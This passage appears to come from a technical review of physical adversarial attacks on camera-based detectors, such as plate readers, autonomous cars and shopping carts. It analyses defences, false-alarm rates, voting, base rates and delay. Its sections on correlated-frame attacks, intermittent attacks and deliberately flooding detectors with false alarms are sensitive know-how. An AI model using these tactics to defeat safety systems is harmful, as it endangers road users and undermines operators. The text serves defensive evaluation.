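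A law can limit attacks that software misses, because an officer can see a sticker whether or not the camera reads the plate. But the nearly invisible sticker Jordan hopes for would be hard for an officer to notice too. Such a law is most likely to deter otherwise law-abiding people who want privacy, since they risk a penalty for something they could easily give up, and it should deter a driver on the way to a robbery much less. Rules about plates don't obviously apply to a wrap that leaves the plate clear, although covering the windows with any pattern makes a car unsafe to drive.

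### Who uses these patterns, and how often

Laboratory studies usually assume an attacker who wants to cause harm and hides the attempt. Swearingen and Jordan want privacy and publicize their work, as does Max Harari, who designed a greyscale pattern for a frame around the plate, according to The Blaze. 404 Media's *This digital camouflage shirt confuses AI powered surveillance cameras* describes a patterned shirt that the artist Simon Weckert made in response to police cameras at a Berlin underground station. At an earlier Def Con, the designer Kate Rose showed clothes printed with imitation licence plates, which Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* describes as a way to confuse plate readers. Rose's clothes are closer to an appearing attack, since they could fill the records with plates that aren't there.

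An official quoted in Biometric Update's *Novel techniques that can trick object detection systems sounds familiar alarm* predicted in 2019 that a terrorist group or a hostile state would very likely use such methods in an attack. The cases described here are demonstrations, products and protests, not attacks of that kind. RAND argues that the US military should judge adversarial attacks by whether they are practical and what effect they would have in the real world. By that standard, a whole-car wrap is a poor choice for a criminal, who could instead steal a plate or break the camera. Whittaker reports that more Americans than ever are destroying Flock's cameras.

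Nobody has published a count of attempts to fool cameras in service. Swearingen's crowdfunding campaign raised more than $40,000 against a goal of $5,000, but he planned to make only about 250 items, 50 each of five products, and none of them was a car wrap. Jordan's video has had about three million views, which shows interest rather than use.

Operators' records would probably not provide a reliable count either. A car that the software never detects may leave no entry, and a misread plate looks like an ordinary error. In the tests by Kalidasu and Ganapathy, the reader often missed the plate even when the car had no border. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) lists "dangerous inaccuracies" among the problems with plate-reading cameras in use. An alarm for every failed reading would therefore also flag drivers who had done nothing to their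 cars.

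## Many frames, false alarms and delay

Most tests of these defences report a false positive rate per frame or per picture. An operator also needs to know how many false alarms to expect in an hour, how likely an alert is to indicate a real attack, and whether it would come early enough to be useful. Even a low rate per frame can produce an intolerable number of false alarms on a camera that runs all day.

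### From frames to hours

SentiNet wrongly flagged 9.8% of harmless frames in the banana video. At 30 frames a second, that is about three false alarms a second. No driver or guard could respond to that many, so a usable system would have to combine frames before raising an alert.

Chou and colleagues suggest one decision for every ten frames, by majority vote. Suppose an alert requires at least six flagged frames out of ten, each harmless frame has a probability *f* = 0.098 of a flag, and the frames are independent of each other. The chance of a false alert in a block of ten is then a binomial sum:

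$$P(\text{false alert}) = \sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k} f^k (1-f)^{10-k} \approx 0.00013$$

A camera makes 10,800 such decisions an hour, so this comes to about 1.4 false alerts an hour. The vote would lose almost no detections. If SentiNet flags each attacked frame with a probability of 93.7%, it flags at least six of ten attacked frames 99.98% of the time.

The improvement depends almost entirely on errors being independent from frame to frame. If all ten frames in a block share one outcome, 9.8% of the decisions are wrong, or about 1,060 an hour. Voting can even raise the false alert rate slightly. Suppose a reflection is in view for 10% of the day, and SentiNet flags 98% of frames during that time and none otherwise. It still wrongly flags 9.8% of frames, but the vote raises a false alert in 10% of blocks.

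In the banana video, the vote removed every error, so the false alarms there were not all bunched together. But the 610 harmless frames make only 61 blocks, or about 20 seconds of film. By the rule of three, no errors in 61 blocks is still compatible with false alerts in about 5% of blocks, or more than 500 an hour. The true rate for that camera and table could be anywhere from a nuisance to too high for the system to be usable.

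### A detector for image sequences

Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, measured what voting adds on real traffic signs. Their system extends VisionGuard, an earlier detector for single images, by taking a vote over the most recent frames of the same sign. VisionGuard gives the classifier the picture and a copy with altered brightness, and flags the picture if the two sets of class probabilities differ by more than a threshold. Changing the brightness should not change the label of a clean sign, but it often disrupts the effect of adversarial stickers.

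They also proved a condition under which voting must help. If a single-image detector is right with probability *p* above one half, and its errors are independent, then voting over *L* frames is more accurate than using one whenever

$$L > \frac{2\left[\ln 2 - \ln(1-p)\right]}{(2p-1)^2}$$

The team used a smartphone to film stop, yield and 35 mph signs in daylight, both clean and with RP2 stickers. Each video lasted about 12 seconds and started about 15 metres from the sign. The researchers had set the detector's threshold on separate pictures, which makes the results more trustworthy than if they had tuned it on the videos. The table shows how often the detector flagged clean signs and attacked signs when the classifier was LISA-CNN.

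| Sign | False alarms, one frame | Ten frames | 30 frames | Attacks detected, one frame | Ten frames | 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 12.6% | 11.4% | 9.6% | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 35 mph | 14.6% | 12.6% | 4.2% | 95.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Yield | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0% | 86.3% | 89.8% | 90.2% |

For the clean stop sign, *p* is 0.874, and the formula requires about ten frames. If errors had been independent, a ten-frame vote would have cut false alarms from 12.6% to under 1%, but it cut them only to 11.4%. Ten neighbouring frames of this sign gave the detector little more information than one.

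The filming may have made this worse. The camera covered at most 15 metres in 12 seconds, which is walking pace, so neighbouring frames were more alike than they would be from a moving car. But a car at 25 mph covers 15 metres in 1.3 seconds, enough time for about 40 frames, so a 30-frame vote would use up most of the approach. That vote still wrongly flagged the clean stop sign 9.6% of the time.

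Voting also makes a bad detector worse. Kaur and colleagues tried the same vote with a detector built to find digital noise. It recognized attacked 35 mph signs in 34% of single frames, but in only 11% of cases when it voted over all the frames so far. An operator therefore has to check that the single-image detector is right more than half the time on each kind of object before adding a vote.

VisionGuard takes 18 milliseconds per image, fast enough to check every frame of ordinary video. The vote takes a few millionths of a second. The stickers were computed to fool the classifier, not the detector. The method also assumes that a tracker can follow the sign from frame to frame, which a hiding attack could prevent.

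### Attackers can choose which frames fail

An attacker can also deliberately make a detector's errors in neighbouring frames go together. In *MotionPatch*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) used street scenes reconstructed from driving recordings to compute a clothing pattern that hides a walking pedestrian. One term in their calculation compares the detector's confidence in each pair of neighbouring frames and pushes the higher value down towards the lower one. This targets the moments when the detector briefly finds the person again, which a tracker or a vote relies on. In simulation, adding this term raised the attack success rate per frame from 74.5% to 85%.

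They also filmed a person walking in the printed pattern. The detector YOLOv5 found the person in 7.5% of daytime frames and 25.4% of nighttime frames. Those rates don't show whether the detections came in enough consecutive frames for a tracker to follow the person.

A better measure is the longest unbroken stretch without a detection. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) uses it in a small road test. A pedestrian wore an A4 patch on the chest while a phone filmed from a car approaching from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h. With a blank sheet of paper as a control, the detector's confidence score for the person stayed above 90%. If defence tests reported the same measure for attacks and for false alarms, an operator could work out how many frames a vote needs to cover.

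An attacker who can switch an attack on and off can instead keep the flagged frames below a majority. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed the cameras of two simulated self-driving systems in every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh, and found that intermittent disturbance was enough to cause catastrophic failures. An attack present in one frame out of four cannot produce six flags in ten frames. Their attacks were blur, electrical interference and digitally inserted objects, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a printed patch, which stays in view, and is more relevant to lasers and screens.

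### How many alerts would be real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts if attacks are rare. Let *r* be the share of inputs that are attacks, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is real:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{t\,r}{t\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

Nobody has measured *r*, the share of inputs that are attacks, for any camera in service. If it were one in 100,000, ten million inputs would include 100 attacks. At its rates from the banana video, SentiNet would flag about 94 of those attacks and about 980,000 harmless inputs. Roughly one alert in 10,000 would be real.

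Raising the detection rate *t* from 93.7% to 100% would add only six correct alerts, so the false positive rate has to come down. For half of all alerts to be real at this attack rate, SentiNet could flag only about one harmless input in 107,000, or about one false alarm an hour at 30 frames a second. If ten-frame votes worked as well as predicted by the calculation that assumes independent errors, and one block in 100,000 contained an attack, about one alert in 14 would be real. If the errors instead affect all ten frames together, voting doesn't help, and only one alert in 10,000 would be real.

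The result is just as sensitive to the attack rate. Suppose one item in 1,000 that goes into a smart shopping cart carries a patch that works. In its easiest scenario, X-Detect caught 92% of such patches, and its false alert rate could have been as high as 0.18%. Even at that upper limit, about a third of its alerts would be real. A detector that would be useless on a motorway, where attacks are rarer, can therefore give useful alerts in a shop with a shoplifting problem.

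For a vehicle, counting encounters makes more sense than counting frames. Wang and colleagues, who tested the four production cars, calculate that judging attacks by single frames can misstate their success over a whole drive by about 50 percentage points. Single-frame rates can also mislead about false alarms. In an encounter with a sign lasting 100 frames, a vote across the frames would be likely to raise a false alert if 60 were wrongly flagged, but not if only one was.

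### PhySense: checking whether an object behaves like its label

A defence can also reduce false alarms by using more kinds of evidence instead of more frames. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) built a system that checks whether an object looks, moves and interacts as its label implies. If a patch makes a detector report a car as a pedestrian, the object's four-metre length and the way it follows the car in front still don't fit that label.

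PhySense first converts each two-dimensional box into a three-dimensional box, from which it estimates the object's position, speed and acceleration. It then gathers evidence about the object's attributes, behaviour and interactions. The attributes are size and surface texture, and the software samples texture at eight random places so that a patch is unlikely to cover them all. A neural network recognizes behaviour, such as turning left, from the object's recent movements. Fixed rules pick out pairs of objects that are close together or about to cross paths, and identify interactions such as a vehicle giving way to a cyclist.

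A conditional random field, a statistical model that labels connected things jointly, combines the evidence. In simplified form, PhySense looks for the set of labels that maximizes

$$E = \sum_k \Big[\sum_{a} p(y_k \mid a) + w_1(y_k) \sum_{b} p_b(k)\Big] + \sum_{(k,j)} w_2(y_k, y_j)\, I_{kj}$$

Here *y_k* is the label of object *k*, and *p*(*y_k* | *a*) is the probability of that label given an attribute *a*. The term *p_b*(*k*) is the probability that the object shows behaviour *b*, counting only behaviours that suit the label. *I_kj* is 1 if objects *k* and *j* interact and 0 if they don't. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are learned in training. If the resulting label differs from the detector's, PhySense raises an alert and can substitute its own label. Once the two labels for an object match, PhySense carries the label forward to later frames, which saves time.

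The main test used 53,829 short sequences of single objects, from two collections of real driving recordings (nuScenes and KITTI) and the CARLA simulator. The researchers inserted the patches digitally and adjusted them as each object turned. They counted only sequences in which the detector was right without the patch and wrong with it. PhySense detected at least 99.6% of these errors in every collection and gave the correct label for at least 98%. Size was the most useful evidence, and without it the share of correct labels fell to 70%.

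The false positive rate was about 5% on nuScenes and in CARLA, and zero on KITTI. The rate is per object, not per frame, so at a junction with 20 objects in view, a 5% rate would mean one false mismatch on average. Most of the errors confused cars with trucks, which would seldom change what a vehicle does, so an operator could ignore those alerts. Yu and colleagues also report a false negative rate of about 5% on nuScenes, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate above 99% on the same data.

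They tested two of the other defences against the same attacks. PercepGuard, which checks only how an object's bounding box moves across the picture, detected 95.9% of them but wrongly flagged 23.3% of harmless objects. Jujutsu missed 79.8%, because the patches did not fool the detector when moved to other objects. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in SentiNet.

For the road test, the team drove a 2023 Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours through car parks, residential streets and main roads. The target vehicles carried printed patches, screens or projected patterns. The attacks targeted YOLOv3, which ran on recordings from the Tesla's cameras, so the experiment did not test Tesla's own software. Yu and colleagues describe the share of correct labels as comparable to the earlier results, with a slight drop when passing traffic blocked the view. Screens and projections often failed in daylight,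 so the team tested them mainly in the dark.

These drives are more like ordinary traffic than most tests of defences are, but they are short for measuring false alarms. Even if PhySense had raised no false alarms in 8.6 hours, its true rate could be as high as about one every three hours, by the rule of three.

An adaptive attacker has to make the detector and PhySense give the same wrong label, and keep doing so as the vehicles move. When the researchers aimed patches at the texture and behaviour checks, 12% got past PhySense in at least one sequence. Patches aimed at its final output worked in 7% of cases, and attempts to exploit the labels it carries forward never worked. These kinds of patches rarely succeeded in physical tests. As with X-Detect, part of the system prevents an attacker from improving a pattern in small, calculated steps, so the team used a trial-and-error search. They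 say that a search with more time and computing power could do better.

PhySense distinguishes only bicycles, buses, pedestrians, cars and trucks, so it doesn't check traffic signs. It also needs a detected object, so it has nothing to check if an attack hides the object completely.

### Delay as distance

A late alert may be useless to a car. At 25 mph, a car travels 11.2 metres a second, so it covers 28 metres in the 2.5 seconds SentiNet takes. It then needs another 10 metres to stop under hard braking.

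The table converts the time each defence takes to process one image into the distance travelled at the same speed. Zheng and colleagues measured the times for SAC, NutNet, NAPGuard, LGS and PAD on the same task. The times for the other defences come from their developers.

| Defence | Time per image | Distance at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| VisionGuard | 18 ms | 0.2 m |
| PhySense | 37 ms | 0.4 m |
| SAC | 44 ms | 0.5 m |
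| NutNet | 71 ms | 0.8 m |
| TaintRadar | 80 ms | 0.9 m |
| NAPGuard | 0.46 s | 5 m |
| LGS | 0.83 s | 9 m |
| SentiNet | 2.5 s | 28 m |
| PAD | About 30 s | 335 m |

These times depend heavily on the computer and the code. LGS took 0.83 seconds in the benchmark but only about 10 milliseconds in the hijacking simulation by Sun and colleagues. Engineers could probably speed up several of the others too. Yu and colleagues cut PhySense's running time from about 70 milliseconds to 37 by running some of its steps at the same time. In a simulator, the delay moved the car's path by less than 3 centimetres on average.

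A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds. VisionGuard can check each frame before the next arrives, but SentiNet, running on one processor, could check only one in 75. That weakens the case for correcting SentiNet's false alarms in a car by voting across frames, because ten checks in a row would take 25 seconds, in which the car would travel 280 metres at about 40 km/h. More processors would let SentiNet check frames in parallel, but the first result would still arrive 2.5 seconds after its frame.

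Voting adds a delay of its own, even for a fast detector. If *τ* is the time to check one image, *w* the time it takes to collect the frames for a vote, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration, the car needs a total distance of

$$d = v(\tau + w) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The tenth frame arrives 0.3 seconds after the first. With VisionGuard and hard braking at 6 m/s², *d* is about 14 metres at 25 mph. With SentiNet and enough processors to check all ten frames at once, *d* is about 42 metres. A detector that becomes reliable only 10 metres from the sign is too late in either case.

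Raising the alert threshold usually delays detection. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured this in a driving simulator with a detector that accumulates evidence of unfamiliar images over time. With one setting, it raised false alarms in 2 of 108 ordinary episodes and took 15 frames on average to react to an unfamiliar one. A slightly higher threshold cut the false alarms to one and raised the delay to 21 frames. The best setting had no false alarms and a delay of 13 frames, so tuning can reduce both false alarms and delay. But no false alarms in 108 episodes is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3% per episode.

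Delay matters far less in a shop, or for a roadside camera whose operator can review recordings the next day.

### What each response costs

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what follows an alert. Suppose responding to a real attack prevents harm *H*, and responding to a false alarm costs *C*. If *p* is the probability that an alert is real, responding pays off on average when

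$$p H > (1-p)\,C$$

If one alert in 10,000 is real, the harm prevented by responding to it has to be about 10,000 times the harm a false response causes. Slowing down a little might be justified on that basis when the harm prevented is a crash, but emergency braking wouldn't be, because it can cause a crash itself.

The simplest response to a flagged image is to reject it. This suits a door lock, which can safely stay locked, but is dangerous for a car facing a hiding attack. If the car discards every flagged image of a stop sign, the sign never reaches its planner, which is the outcome the attacker wanted.

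Masking the patch lets the system continue without human help. Zheng and colleagues found that filling the area with black usually works, though some defences did much worse on irregularly shaped patches. A false alarm can itself do harm, as when PAD blacked out people. PhySense can replace the label instead, which avoids this problem because the car still detects the object, even if the new label is wrong.

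A car that slows down needs less room to stop if the danger turns out to be real. Slowing from 25 to 20 mph cuts the braking distance by about a third, from 10.4 to 6.7 metres. Passengers might put up with slowing down for one or two false alerts an hour, but with several hundred the car would be driving slowly most of the time. Sahu and colleagues also mention a safe halt as an option, which is far more disruptive and creates a hazard for the traffic behind.

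Checking with another sensor, such as a scale or a radar, can filter out false alarms before anyone has to act on them, but those sensors make mistakes too. PhySense's accuracy fell to 85.6% when Yu and colleagues based its three-dimensional boxes on a laser scanner instead of a camera, because the scanner's software sometimes missed objects even when the scanner was not under attack.

Having a person check each alert works only when there are few alerts. A supermarket with 1,000 customers a day, each buying 20 items, could get up to about 35 false alerts a day at X-Detect's upper limit. Staff could handle that if they treated an alert as a reason to look at the item, not as proof of theft. Three alerts a second would overwhelm any control room, and a driver who learns that the warnings are nearly always false will stop reacting to them.

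### Setting off alarms on purpose

An attacker can cause false alarms on purpose so that people stop trusting a detector. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes inputs that make an attack detector raise an alarm while the model it protects keeps giving correct answers. A moderator who checks these alerts finds nothing wrong and may end up ignoring or removing the detector. The work covers text, such as posts that a website screens for hate speech, not images.

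The same approach should be possible with cameras, and it may be easier than evading a detector. A patch that evades SentiNet has to fool the classifier without looking like an attack, but someone who only wants to trigger alerts could print copies of an old, well-known patch and stick them up along a street. Each alert would be correct, but an operator facing hundreds would have trouble noticing the one that mattered. In a shop, a prankster could put stickers on the products so that honest customers trigger the alerts.

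The harm an alert can do depends on how the car responds. If the car halts whenever it suspects an attack, an attacker can stop it with a sheet of paper. If it masks the suspicious area, an attacker might try to make it mask a real pedestrian or sign. Attackers gain less from a mild response such as slowing down, which is another reason to prefer one when most alerts are false.

Chou and colleagues suggest extending SentiNet to catch patches that fail to fool the classifier, by also testing the labels the classifier ranks second or third. This could expose attackers while they are still experimenting. It would also make false alarms easier to provoke, since a patch could set off the alarm without fooling the classifier.

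The adaptive attacks on the detectors compared here all tried to prevent an alert, so there is no measurement of how easily someone could cause one with a printed pattern. An operator could limit the damage by grouping repeated alerts from the same place or by sending someone to remove the pattern. Both are easier with a fixed camera than with a fleet of cars.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the main physical and system-level tests. The rates are per frame, video, object or drive, depending on the test, so a higher rate doesn't mean a better defence. Several defences repair the image or strengthen the model without raising an alarm, and for these the table gives the effect on the attack. The false alarm rates come from prepared recordings, not from weeks of ordinary service.

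| Case | Level of realism | Sample | Detection or effect on the attack | False alarms | Adaptive attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet, patch beside a banana | Printed, staged | 541 attacked and 610 harmless frames | 93.7% of frames detected | 9.8% of frames | Digitally |
| TaintRadar, patch beside a banana | Printed, staged | 598 attacked and 600 harmless frames | 88.6% of frames detected | 0.2% of frames | Digitally |
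| Jujutsu, patch beside a phone | Printed, staged | About 430 attacked frames | 96% of successful attacks detected | 3% | Digitally |
| SentiNet, light projected on a stop sign | Physical, staged | Random frames from videos | About 4% of frames detected | Not reported | No |
| Infrared detector, moving car | Staged outdoors | 1,158 attacked and 476 harmless images | About 75% of images detected | 3.4% of images | No |
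| X-Detect, voting version | Printed, staged in a shopping cart | 1,700 attacked and 1,700 harmless videos | 85% to 92% of successful attacks detected | 0% to 4% of videos | Yes, against relaxed settings |
| VisionGuard with a ten-frame vote | Stickers on real signs | Five videos of each clean sign | 90% to 99.8% of frames detected | 3% to 13% of frames | No |
| PhySense | Digital patches, then 8.6 hours of driving | 53,829 object sequences, plus the drives | Over 99% of errors detected in the digital tests | 0% to 5% of objects in the digital tests | Yes, digitally and physically |
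| Benchmark of 11 defences | Digital, then printed | 94,000 images, then 540 frames | Best average AP of 77% on digital images, against 31% undefended | PAD blacked out people | Digitally |
| Spectral decomposition with adversarial training | Printed clothing | 192 frames for each kind of clothing | AP of 100%, against 0.2% and 6% undefended | No alarm | Digitally |
| ARMOR, patches on car roofs | Printed, on real cars | Model trained on 780 images | Average confidence of 0.75, against 0.38 with ordinary training | No alarm | Digitally |
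| AdROD, patch on a stop sign | Printed, on a private road | Repeated approaches from 20 metres | Sign missed in 5.8% of frames with the on-demand version | Not comparable | Digitally, always-on version only |
| LGS against a screen that steers a car | Simulation | 14 routes | Successful hijackings cut from 13 to 9 | No alarm | No |
| Four production cars, no added defence | Commercial products, staged | 90 drives past attacked signs | Sign hidden in 6 drives | No alarm | No |
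| Wrapped Yaris and a Flock camera | Commercial product, staged | No count published | Camera failed to trigger only with the windows covered | No alarm | No |
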